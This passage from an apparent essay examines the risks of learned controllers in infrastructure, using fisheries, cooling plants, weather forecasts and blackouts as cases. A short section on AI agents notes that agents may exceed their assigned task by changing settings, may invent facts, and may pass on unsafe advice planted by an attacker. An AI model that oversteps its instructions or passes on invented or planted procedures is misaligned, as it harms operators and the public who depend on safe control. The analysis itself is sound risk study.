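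Feedback is also slow. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes, so in three hours they could see the results of 12 rounds of adjustments. Someone who sets a yearly fishing quota needs 12 years to see as many. Starfish outbreaks begin roughly every 15 years and take at least a decade to move down the reef, so a manager might see two or three in a career. Reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, so developers have to train on a simulator, and with so little data it is hard to tell whether the simulator is accurate.

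A plant that makes a bad batch of butadiene loses money but can make the next batch better, whereas no later decision can bring back a species that has disappeared.

An ecosystem is also harder to shut down than a chemical plant, and in this respect it is more like a power grid. Operators at Yokkaichi can shut down the whole column if they have to. Staff can switch off a Felixer, but the cats it targets will still be there. If a fishery agency turns off the AI that sets its quotas, it still has to choose a quota, and closing the fishery altogether may ruin the people who depend on it for a living.

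Finally, people disagree about what the controller should aim for, and the right aim can differ between neighboring areas. In the Felixer trial, managers wanted no cats inside a fenced reserve, but they deliberately let a few into the larger area next to it so that reintroduced native animals would evolve to cope with predators. A controller rewarded for every cat it killed would suit the first area but defeat the purpose of the second.

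### A quota that is slightly too high

A hypothetical fishery shows how hidden states and slow feedback combine. The stock is *B* tonnes of fish, and each year it grows by

0.4 × *B* × (1 − *B*/1000)

Growth is low when there are few fish to breed and when the stock nears 1,000 tonnes, the most the sea can support. Growth peaks when the stock is 500 tonnes, where it is 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes. This is the largest catch the fishery can sustain.

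The stock starts at 500 tonnes. A controller has to choose one fixed quota, and its developers trained it on a simulator in which the growth rate is 0.5 instead of 0.4. In the simulator, growth at 500 tonnes is 125 tonnes a year, so the controller sets a quota of 125 and expects the stock to stay where it is. This is what happens instead, in tonnes:

| Year | Stock at start | Growth | Catch | Stock at end |
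|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 125 | 475 |
| 2 | 475 | 100 | 125 | 450 |
| 3 | 450 | 99 | 125 | 424 |
| 4 | 424 | 98 | 125 | 396 |
| 5 | 396 | 96 | 125 | 367 |
| 6 | 367 | 93 | 125 | 335 |
| 7 | 335 | 89 | 125 | 299 |
| 8 | 299 | 84 | 125 | 258 |
| 9 | 258 | 77 | 125 | 210 |
| 10 | 210 | 66 | 125 | 151 |
| 11 | 151 | 51 | 125 | 77 |
| 12 | 77 | 28 | 106 | 0 |

In the first year the stock falls by 5%. A survey that is accurate to within 10% could easily miss this, or even show a rise. Fishers notice nothing either, because they land their full 125 tonnes every year until the last. The decline also speeds up, from 25 tonnes in year 1 to 74 tonnes in year 11, because a smaller stock grows less while the catch stays the same.

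Finding the right growth rate late doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the managers discover the error after three years and cut the quota to 100 tonnes, the correct sustainable maximum. The stock is now 424 tonnes and grows by only 98, so it keeps shrinking. The quota has to go below 100 tonnes for the stock to recover, and the longer the managers wait, the lower it has to go. If they ban fishing only at the end of year 11, a real population as small as the stock is at that point might not recover at all, and even in this example the stock needs seven years to get back above 500 tonnes.

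The error in the simulator was modest, and nothing malfunctioned. Fisheries scientists often test harvest rules against many simulated stocks before using them, and such testing could well have revealed the problem with this quota. With enough surveys, managers would also eventually notice that the stock was below the 500 tonnes the simulator predicted. But a model's predictions can remain accurate while the fishery does badly.

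### The forecast trap

Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, used simulated fisheries to show that better forecasts can lead to worse management. The first simulation contains striped bass, cormorants and three species of herring that both eat. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and must choose a fixed level of fishing at the start. Half of the manager's score depends on the cormorants, and the other half is split evenly between the catches of bass and herring.

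The manager can use either of two simplified models. Model A predicts the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but the best policy according to it earns only 38% of the highest possible score. Model B gets the food web wrong and predicts too many bass and too few cormorants, yet the policy based on it scores almost as well as possible. If the manager follows the policy based on Model A, both populations decline steadily, as the model predicts, so the manager has no reason to suspect that a better policy exists.

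To find out why this happens, Boettiger turned to a simpler fishery with one species, where the manager sets a new catch limit every year. An algorithm computed the best policy for each model, so a poorly chosen policy could not explain a poor result. Over 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each, Model 2 again forecast much better than Model 1 but led to fewer fish and lower profits.

Boettiger's manager ended up with smaller catches and stocks when it learned from data than when it ignored the data. The manager started out 99% confident in Model 1, which had the better policy, but after one round of data it was almost certain that Model 2 was right. Widening the choice to 42 models helped a little, but the learning manager still did worse than one who ignored the data.

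Good management of this fishery depends mainly on knowing the stock size at which growth peaks, because the best policy is roughly to keep the stock there. Model 1 has the wrong growth rates but puts the peak in nearly the right place. Model 2 follows the true growth curve closely overall but puts the peak at too small a stock, so its policy overfishes.

The collapsing fishery above fits this explanation. Its simulator had the wrong growth rate but correctly placed peak growth at a stock of 500 tonnes. If the controller had been free to set a new catch each year, and had taken only the fish above 500 tonnes, the simulator would have predicted a catch of 125 tonnes. The actual catch would have been 100 tonnes, which the stock could sustain. The wrong growth rate led to collapse because the designers allowed only a fixed quota. However, the flexible rule needs a reasonably good count of the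 fish, which managers often lack.

Boettiger acknowledges that simulations can't show how common the trap is in practice. Managers rarely judge models by forecasts alone, and in the one-species case a wide enough range of models would eventually have solved the problem. The comparison also somewhat favors the manager who doesn't learn. That manager does well because Boettiger supplied 99% confidence in the better policy at the start, an advantage a real manager wouldn't have.

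Still, the result weakens the case for judging an AI adviser by whether its predictions come true. Boettiger suggests other safeguards, such as choosing policies that do acceptably under many different models, or occasionally trying an action that is not optimal under any of the models. A manager stuck with Model 2 could cut the quota for a few years and see whether the stock responds as predicted. Boettiger also notes that some reinforcement learning needs no forecasts, but warns that these methods are poorly understood and have their own risks. The trap therefore gives more reason to be cautious about accurate forecasters, whether or not they use AI, than about learned controllers in particular.

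### Who chooses the states, actions and reward

Both fisheries depended heavily on choices people made before any learning began. This is the central point of Chapman and colleagues, including Boettiger. They argue that chess has rules that define the possible positions, the moves and who has won, but an environmental problem does not. Whoever sets up the learning therefore has to decide what the AI observes (the states), what it may do (the actions) and what counts as success (the reward). Those decisions determine which interests the AI can take into account.

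If the state contains only the size of one fish stock, the AI can't respond to the seabirds that eat those fish. Adding the birds to the state lets it respond to them, but doing so won't increase its reward unless the reward also depends on the birds. In Boettiger's simulation, cormorants made up half of the reward. A fishing cooperative would probably have given them less weight and a bird charity more, and the same algorithm would have produced a different "optimal" policy for each. The choice of actions matters too, because an AI that can only set quotas will never propose closing a spawning ground for two months, even if that would be better for everyone.

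Chapman and colleagues conclude that power may pass to the developers of such systems, including private technology companies, even where officials keep the final say, because the officials would be choosing among options that someone else had defined. Chapman and colleagues also ask who would be responsible if a stock collapsed under an AI's quotas.

One could object that conventional fisheries models also leave things out, and that agencies have always decided whose interests count. Chapman and colleagues largely accept this, but claim that reinforcement learning brings in new decision-makers and makes the result harder to question, because a neural network doesn't show which features of the situation led to a decision.

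That last claim depends on how complicated the system is. If the only input is the size of one stock, anyone can plot the catch that the AI would set at each stock size and argue about the graph. This is impossible once the inputs include dozens of species, prices and weather. Adding inputs can represent more interests, but it makes the policy harder for the people affected to examine.

The claim about technology companies is more speculative, because it rests on the companies' growing role in satellite data, and Chapman and colleagues give no example of a company that has shaped a quota through reinforcement learning. Their recommendations seem sensible whether or not the claim is right. These are to consult the communities that depend on the resource when defining the problem, avoid proprietary software, and document how developers trained and tuned the system.

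### Farmers and satellites

Unlike chemicals such as butadiene, people change their behaviour when they are monitored. The burning of crop stubble in northern India appears to be a large example.

Farmers in Punjab and Haryana burn the stubble left by the rice harvest, and the smoke contributes to Delhi's severe air pollution. According to the Deccan Herald's *Punjab, Haryana farmers change stubble burning time window to avoid satellite detection*, the official count of fires relies on three satellites that pass over between 10.30 a.m. and 1.30 p.m. NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India* reports that farmers used to light most fires between 1 and 2 p.m. and now light most between 4 and 6 p.m. The atmospheric scientist Hiren Jethva found this shift using a South Korean satellite that collects data every ten minutes. The Indian research group iFOREST found that over 90% of Punjab's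 large fires in 2024 and 2025 came after 3 p.m., compared with 3% in 2021.

The change in timing is well established, since several groups found it using different satellites. The farmers' motive is less certain. ThePrint's *Are farm fires going uncounted?* reports that scientists at India's space agency think farmers "likely" wanted to avoid detection, but satellite data can't show intent.

The official figures became misleading. They showed a fall of about 90% in fires, while iFOREST's measurements of burnt land, as reported by NDTV, showed a fall of 37% in Punjab between 2022 and 2025 and 25% in Haryana since 2019. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that farmers did burn less and that the official count greatly exaggerated the improvement.

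None of these accounts attributes the problem to AI, and an ordinary counting system with a predictable schedule is enough to cause it. But an AI that used the same counts would repeat the error. If it were rewarded for reducing the number of detected fires, it would count an undetected fire at 5 p.m. as a success, and it might recommend whatever policy had pushed farmers to burn later.

Animals can also adapt. In the Felixer trial, a device with no poison loaded fired and startled a collared cat. Researchers tracked the cat for another nine months, and although it was sometimes near other Felixers, none photographed it again.

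## How learned controllers fail, compared with programmed ones

An engineer who entered the simulated fishery's mistaken growth rate into a spreadsheet would have set the same ruinous quota as the controller. The failures of learned controllers therefore support the second premise, that AI fails in ways existing checks miss, only if they differ from those of the programs and people the controllers replace, or get past the tests that catch ordinary faults.

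Some of the most detailed evidence comes from two live tests on cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane let a learned controller run two chiller plants, which make the cold water that cools the air in large buildings. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller chose settings such as water temperatures and pump flows. It replaced a program that followed rules engineers had written.

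### No written rule to check against

An engineer can read a programmed controller's rules before it runs and compare them with what the plant needs. A learned controller is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers rather than readable rules, so a reviewer has to give it situations and judge its responses. This works only if someone can say in advance what a good response would be.

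The cooling controller used neural networks to estimate how much energy the plant would use under each of up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and it usually picked the combination with the lowest estimate. The standard test of such a network is how well it predicts past data. Early versions did well on this test even though their estimates often didn't depend on the settings at all. The old program had rarely varied many of its settings, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and other conditions alone. A network that ignores the settings is useless for control because it gives every combination the same estimate.

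Luo and colleagues found the fault by checking the networks against what cooling engineers know. For example, running one chiller uses less energy than running two when demand is low, but more when demand is high. The team wrote down a few dozen such relationships and made agreement with them the main test for releasing a new version. This sometimes meant accepting less accurate predictions, which fits Boettiger's finding that a model with better forecasts can lead to worse management decisions.

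It was also hard to write down what the controller must not do. The list came to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors should read. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list all such situations beforehand. Some limits conflicted, and at times no permitted action remained. Others were needlessly strict, which the team noticed when the old program took actions the new controller was not allowed to take.

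So the old program had no complete specification either, because nobody had fully recorded what the plant required. But engineers could read its rules to see what it would do, and they lose that option with a learned controller. CISA and its partners warn that this makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, and can lengthen recovery after a fault.

This is fairly good evidence for the second premise, with one reservation. The check that failed to reveal the fault, accuracy on past data, comes from machine learning. Control engineers have long tested equipment by changing one setting and watching the response, which is close to the test that did reveal it.

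### A reward that leaves something out

The reward in the cooling tests was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes, which on its own favours switching everything off. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper that describes a simulator for such plants, includes a beginner's exercise with no temperature limits, where the optimal policy is to run no chillers.

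Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping comfort and equipment protection out of the reward. Their controller first discarded every action it predicted would break a limit, then chose among the rest to keep energy use low. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within most of its limits about as often as the old program did. Designers can therefore avoid the obvious version of this failure if they know which limits to set.

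Subtler omissions are harder to notice. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses this reward for heating and cooling a home with eight zones:

*r*<sub>t</sub> = −*ω* *λ*<sub>E</sub> *P*<sub>t</sub> − (1 − *ω*) *λ*<sub>T</sub> × [*c*(*T*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *c*(*T*<sub>8</sub>)]

Here *P* is the power used, *c*(*T*) is how many degrees a zone's temperature is outside the range from 20 to 26°C, *ω* sets the balance between energy and comfort, and the two *λ*s are scaling constants. Humidity and air movement also affect comfort, but the reward omits them because the test building has no sensors for them. A muggy room at 25°C therefore gets a perfect comfort score.

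Because the reward sums the deviations, the controller also receives the same penalty for one room that is eight degrees too hot as for eight rooms that are each one degree too hot. Squaring the deviations, as the Folsom Reservoir reward does with water shortages, would have penalized the single hot room more heavily.

Designers often add terms to a reward to discourage unwanted behaviour. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study at an Australian university, gives its controller a large negative reward until it meets each hard requirement, and only then counts power use. Further terms discourage switching chillers on and off too often.

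Older automation can also fail because its goal is incomplete. Model predictive control, a widely used form of advanced process control, picks the actions that minimise a cost formula written by an engineer. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that a learning agent maximises its reward "exactly as written", but traces the difficulty of choosing the weights back to these older cost formulas. A controller that follows fixed rules is less exposed, because it does not search for high-scoring actions. The risk comes from optimisation in general, so a plant that already uses model predictive control may add little of it by adopting a learned controller.

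### Conditions outside the training range

A neural network learns patterns from its training data, and those patterns may not hold outside it. Weather forecasting is a large test of this, because the most dangerous weather is often weather that a place has not had before. Forecasting models are not controllers, but grids and reservoirs depend on their forecasts.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The final version appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The team divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into a grid. They counted a record whenever a cell was hotter, colder or windier than at any time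 in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the AI models' training data. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better at nearly every lead time. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times, with the widest gap in forecasts only a few days ahead. The AI models tended to underestimate record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Fischer told Carbon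 Brief, in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

Later work makes the result look less simple. Scoring a model only on records that occurred favours one that predicts records too readily, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other checks, which also favoured HRES. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. They tested three AI models on the year 2022. Their miss rates and false-alarm ratios imply the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred:

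| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. A user is better off with HRES only if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might well be true for a grid operator that risks blackouts in a heatwave, but it might not be for one that pays heavily to keep spare power stations ready.

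Part of the difference comes from what the AI models are trained to predict. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 37.8°C, so a model trained to predict the average will not forecast a record, however good its information is. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly equal information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather the weakest. If so, users could recover many missed records by treating a forecast slightly below the record as a warning. But Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar adjustment on the 2020 forecasts and HRES still performed better, so the two analyses don't fully agree.

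*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with averages by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction brought the physics ensemble down to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for records. Zhang and colleagues had expected such AI models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data, but that now looks doubtful for heat.

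None of these three comparisons covers rain, which matters most for a reservoir. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does, and concludes that after a statistical adjustment to remove systematic errors, AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

In the weather studies, average accuracy, the most common measure of forecast quality, hid a large difference in behaviour on the days that matter most. That is a narrower finding than that AI fails outside its training range. Physics-based forecasts also missed many records, so a grid operator can't escape the problem by avoiding AI. The evidence on plant controllers is thinner. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in novel conditions an automated system may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically, but they give no rates. Conventional controllers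 have a limited range too, as the butadiene column at Yokkaichi showed when the material vaporised rapidly.

### Plants and sensors that slowly change

A controller can also become less accurate without any unusual event. CISA and its partners call this model drift, which they say happens when a model receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change in the production process.

In the cooling tests, several kinds of change made older data a poorer guide to how the plant would respond. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion make a chiller less efficient over months to years, until someone cleans it and its efficiency jumps back up. Thermometer readings slowly drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the instrument. Engineers also made several changes during the tests to the software that passed commands to the equipment.

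Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day on the latest data, and energy savings grew over the three-month test. That is encouraging, but the team suggests that the growth may have come from more data, software fixes during the test, or autumn weather that left more room for savings. Three months is also too short to reveal much about fouling that builds up over years. The reported four years of routine AI operation at Yokkaichi are more relevant to slow drift, although it is unclear from the accounts how long any one version of the model ran.

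Drifting sensors cause errors in programmed controllers as well. If a thermometer reads one degree too low, an ordinary feedback loop will keep the water one degree too warm. The loop handles a fouled chiller better, because it keeps adjusting until the measured temperature is right. But rules about when to start a second chiller go out of date unless an engineer rewrites them, and Luo and colleagues give this as one reason to use a learned controller.

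Drift may therefore favour learned controllers that retrain often. But after retraining, the controller in use differs slightly from the one engineers tested. A programmed controller with outdated rules keeps making the same errors, which makes them easier to find.

### AI agents

AI agents built on language models raise further problems, and the evidence about them is of a different kind. A learned cooling controller can only choose among settings its designers gave it, whereas an agent reads and writes text and acts through other programs, so its mistakes and actions can take many more forms.

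A language model can invent plausible details, such as a valve number or a procedure that does not exist. Many sensor faults are easier to detect, because a stuck or physically impossible reading will fail a simple automatic check. In the hypothetical grid case from Thapa and colleagues, the operator accepts the assistant's unsafe advice because it seems consistent with procedure. Other programs then reuse the same wrong information, so the mistake takes longer to discover. An attacker planted that error, but one that the model invented could look just as convincing.

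Variable output makes testing harder. CISA and its partners explain that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different answers. If an agent answers a particular request unsafely once in 100 times, it has a 90% chance of passing ten trials, and engineers would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A conventional controller normally gives the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same, so an engineer learns much more from a single trial. Learned controllers can vary too. The one in the cooling tests occasionally chose actions partly at random to collect more informative data.

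Agents may also go beyond the task they were given. A loop that controls one valve can only adjust that valve, but an agent asked to diagnose a fault may have access to programs that change settings, and it may treat changing them as part of the job. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators have traditionally secured infrastructure on the assumption that its components behave within known bounds. Designers can restore some of those bounds by restricting the format of the agent's output, as in the treatment-plant example.

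An operator would have to test the agent repeatedly on realistic tasks, including some with missing or contradictory information, to learn how often it invents facts or exceeds its instructions. The risk also depends on where the agent runs. If it runs in a business network, an invented fact affects equipment only if a person or another program acts on it.

### Comparing an AI with what it replaces

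A sceptic can accept that learned controllers have all these weaknesses and still deny that they make a plant less safe, because conventional programs and human operators also fail. The old cooling program also broke some of its limits. Conventional controllers rely on simplified models and on rules that go out of date. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress, too much information and cognitive bias impair human judgement in a crisis, although people remain better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation. The operators who used to set the valves at Yokkaichi by hand probably made some errors that a machine would have avoided.

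This objection is strong because the risk added by adopting AI is the difference between the risk of the learned controller and the risk of the program it replaces, and most of the evidence above concerns only one of them. The cooling tests are useful because they measured both controllers, which ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Engineers had also improved the old program beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline.

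But the tests compared energy use and routine limits, not the risk of an accident. The companies that built the controller also ran the tests, in a season of mostly moderate weather. The savings were smallest when temperature and demand were both high and the equipment was near capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

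To settle the question for a given plant, engineers would need to run the AI and its predecessor under matched conditions and count safety-related events, such as exceeded limits, alarms, emergency shutdowns and human interventions. If people had previously done the job, the comparison would have to include them. The trial would also have to last long enough for equipment to age. Engineers would need a simulator to test both controllers on failed sensors and extreme conditions that would be unsafe to create in the real plant.

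Serious events are too rare for a live trial alone to show whether an AI controller is safer than the one it replaces. Suppose the old controller causes two emergency shutdowns a year and the AI would cause one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need roughly 23 years of operation under each controller. If they counted a milder event, such as an alarm, that happened twice a week under the old controller and once a week under the AI, about 23 weeks under each would be enough. But an AI could cause fewer alarms and still do worse in a rare emergency.

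The cooling tests come closest to this design. The Felixer trial also compared written rules with an AI camera on the same task, but the AI did not run long enough to show that it made fewer errors. ENEOS Materials may already have the records for a better comparison at its Yokkaichi plant. The company could publish how often the plant's alarms and interlocks went off in the years before and after the AI took over. Other changes at the plant would complicate the comparison, but the counts would still be better evidence about safety than the steam savings.

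## Failures that spread through a whole system

The learned controllers described so far each ran one device, one building or one section of a plant. When one goes wrong, the damage usually stays local. The third premise is that AI failures can spread further. Whether they do depends on how the equipment is connected and how much operators have in common.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, when a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, and one of those may overheat and trip too. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail for the same reason without affecting one another. If a hundred pumping stations have the same faulty seal, they may all leak in the same cold week. Systemic risk, the danger to the system as a whole, usually involves a cascade, which a common-mode failure can start by disabling many parts at once.

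Investigators can tell the two apart by asking whether the later failures would have happened without the first. If the first line had held, its neighbours would have stayed in service, but fixing one seal early would not have saved the other 99 pumps. The remedies also differ. Switches that isolate a failing line can stop a cascade but would not protect the pumps, which need seals from different makers.

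### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine two properties. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the one before and there is little spare time, stock or capacity to absorb a mistake. When a system has both, small faults can combine into a situation nobody has met before and grow worse before anyone understands what is happening.

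Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it is built into the system, even if it is rare. He put chemical plants among the systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in complex ways. Dams and power grids were also tightly coupled, but he thought their parts interacted more simply. On this view, adding safety devices only partly solves the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

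AI could make failures more or less likely to spread through a system. It can connect things that used to be separate, such as a forecast on an office computer and a floodgate, and it can let operators run equipment closer to its limits. But it could also detect odd combinations of readings that no person would notice, or hold more water in reserve if its designers reward that.

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than Perrow's criteria would suggest. The researchers attributed this to constant training, staff who reported their own small errors, and people who checked each other's work.

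They also challenged Perrow's claim that no organisation can manage both tight coupling and complex interaction. Perrow held that tight coupling calls for central orders that everyone follows immediately, while complex interaction calls for local staff who are free to improvise. The researchers saw carrier crews do both, following the formal hierarchy in quiet periods and deferring to whoever knew most about the problem in busy ones.

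The debate remains unresolved. A few decades without a disaster can't refute a theory about rare disasters, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later found a series of near misses in the US nuclear weapons programme, despite its apparently excellent record. But Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a safe system has not had its accident yet. The Berkeley research is only conditionally reassuring about AI, because the habits it describes depend on staff seeing small errors and learning from them. A controller that corrects those errors without staff noticing may leave them fewer to learn from.

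### One model in a hundred utilities

A shared AI model is a possible source of common-mode failure, and simple arithmetic shows why average failure rates don't reveal it. Suppose a hundred utilities each have a 1% chance that their controller fails in a given heatwave. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more utilities fail together is the sum, for every *k* from 20 to 100, of

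C(100, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>100−*k*</sup>

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of a hundred. The sum is about 2.5 in 10<sup>20</sup>, which is effectively never. If all hundred use one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1%. In both cases the expected number of failures per heatwave is one.

Two intermediate arrangements are more realistic. In the first, the controllers share a tenth of the risk. One heatwave in a thousand brings down all hundred of them, and in the rest each controller fails independently with a chance of about 0.9%. In the second, the utilities use five different models, with 20 utilities on each, and a model that fails does so at all 20.

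| Arrangement | Expected failures | No failures | 20 or more failures | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent controllers | 1 | 37% | 2.5 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five models | 1 | 95% | 4.9% | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> |
| One model | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The shared model looks safer most of the time. Over ten heatwaves, an industry that uses one model has a 90% chance of having no failures, while an industry with independent controllers would have about ten on average. A regulator who compared their records would probably prefer the shared model, even though it can fail everywhere at once.

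Sharing even a tenth of the risk also raises the chance of 20 failures from practically zero to one in a thousand. Using five models instead of one nearly eliminates the chance of a total collapse, but it makes a 20-utility failure about five times as likely. So splitting the market helps only if the country can cope with 20 failures.

The extremes in the table exaggerate the contrast. Independent failures are unrealistic because the same heatwave strains every utility. Using different suppliers may not make failures much more independent either. The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from several developers but had learned from largely the same historical data, and they tended to underestimate record heat in the same way. A shared model is also unlikely to fail everywhere or nowhere, because utilities have their own data, equipment and fixed limits. The plants at Yokkaichi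 and Fadhili, for example, share a learning algorithm but not a trained controller.

A shared model may also be better than what it replaces, since one correction can reach every utility that uses it. If it cut each utility's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, there would be a tenth as many failures on average, and the chance of 20 or more failing together would be 0.1%. The shared model could still do more harm overall if a hundred simultaneous failures are much worse than a hundred separate ones. Utilities in trouble borrow power and repair crews from their neighbours, which they can't do when the neighbours are in trouble too.

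### Cascades in Ohio and Spain

The large outages below show how failures spread through real infrastructure, and therefore what an AI would have to do to start or worsen one. This makes them useful tests of the premise, although none shows AI causing a failure.

On 14 August 2003, a cascading power failure blacked out parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days. Earlier that afternoon, the alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed, and power lines had touched trees. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by the responsible people and organisations, rather than to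 the software or the trees.

The alarm software was conventional, and no AI was involved. The software did not control the grid, but its failure still mattered because operators relied on it to learn that lines were out of service. An AI that only monitors could contribute to a cascade in the same way.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread much faster. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost electricity, and power was fully restored after about 17 hours. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, gives the following sequence of events.

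| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

High voltage drove the cascade. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth on the grid without doing useful work and raises the voltage if nothing absorbs it. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the generators that remained. The normal emergency defence, which automatically cuts off customers to balance a loss of generation, activated but could not stop a collapse driven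 by overvoltage.

Many generators were also vulnerable to the same cause. Spain allowed voltages on its main grid close to the level at which generators disconnect, so a small rise could disconnect many at once. The panel also found that many protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the system. Renewable plants mostly ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.

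ENTSO-E found no single root cause, and its diagram of contributing causes does not include AI. Damian Cortinas, who chairs its board, said that nothing in the earlier findings indicated a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. If anything, the case supports more automation of some kinds. Spanish operators switched their shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. A fast automatic controller might have helped, whether or not it used AI.

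### A shared update and a shared rule

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was mainly a common-mode failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a routine update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. More than 8 million machines began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Each failed because it had received the same faulty file, not because another machine had infected it. The program that should have checked the file before release was also faulty. The disruption then cascaded to airlines and hospitals, which had to cope without their computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

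AI does not seem to have caused the crash, although CrowdStrike advertises its use of AI. SC Media UK reports that the software read the faulty file with an engine based on regular expressions, which are written patterns for matching text. The case matters for AI because a supplier could deliver AI models in the same way. If it could send a new model to every utility overnight, it could also send a bad one, and the utilities might have no time to see it fail elsewhere first.

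An event in Virginia nine days earlier shows that separately owned systems can also fail together without a common update. Data centres have controls that switch them to batteries and generators when the grid voltage dips. Some controls also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, disconnect the data centre from the grid until its staff reconnect it. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what happened when this rule interacted with another one.

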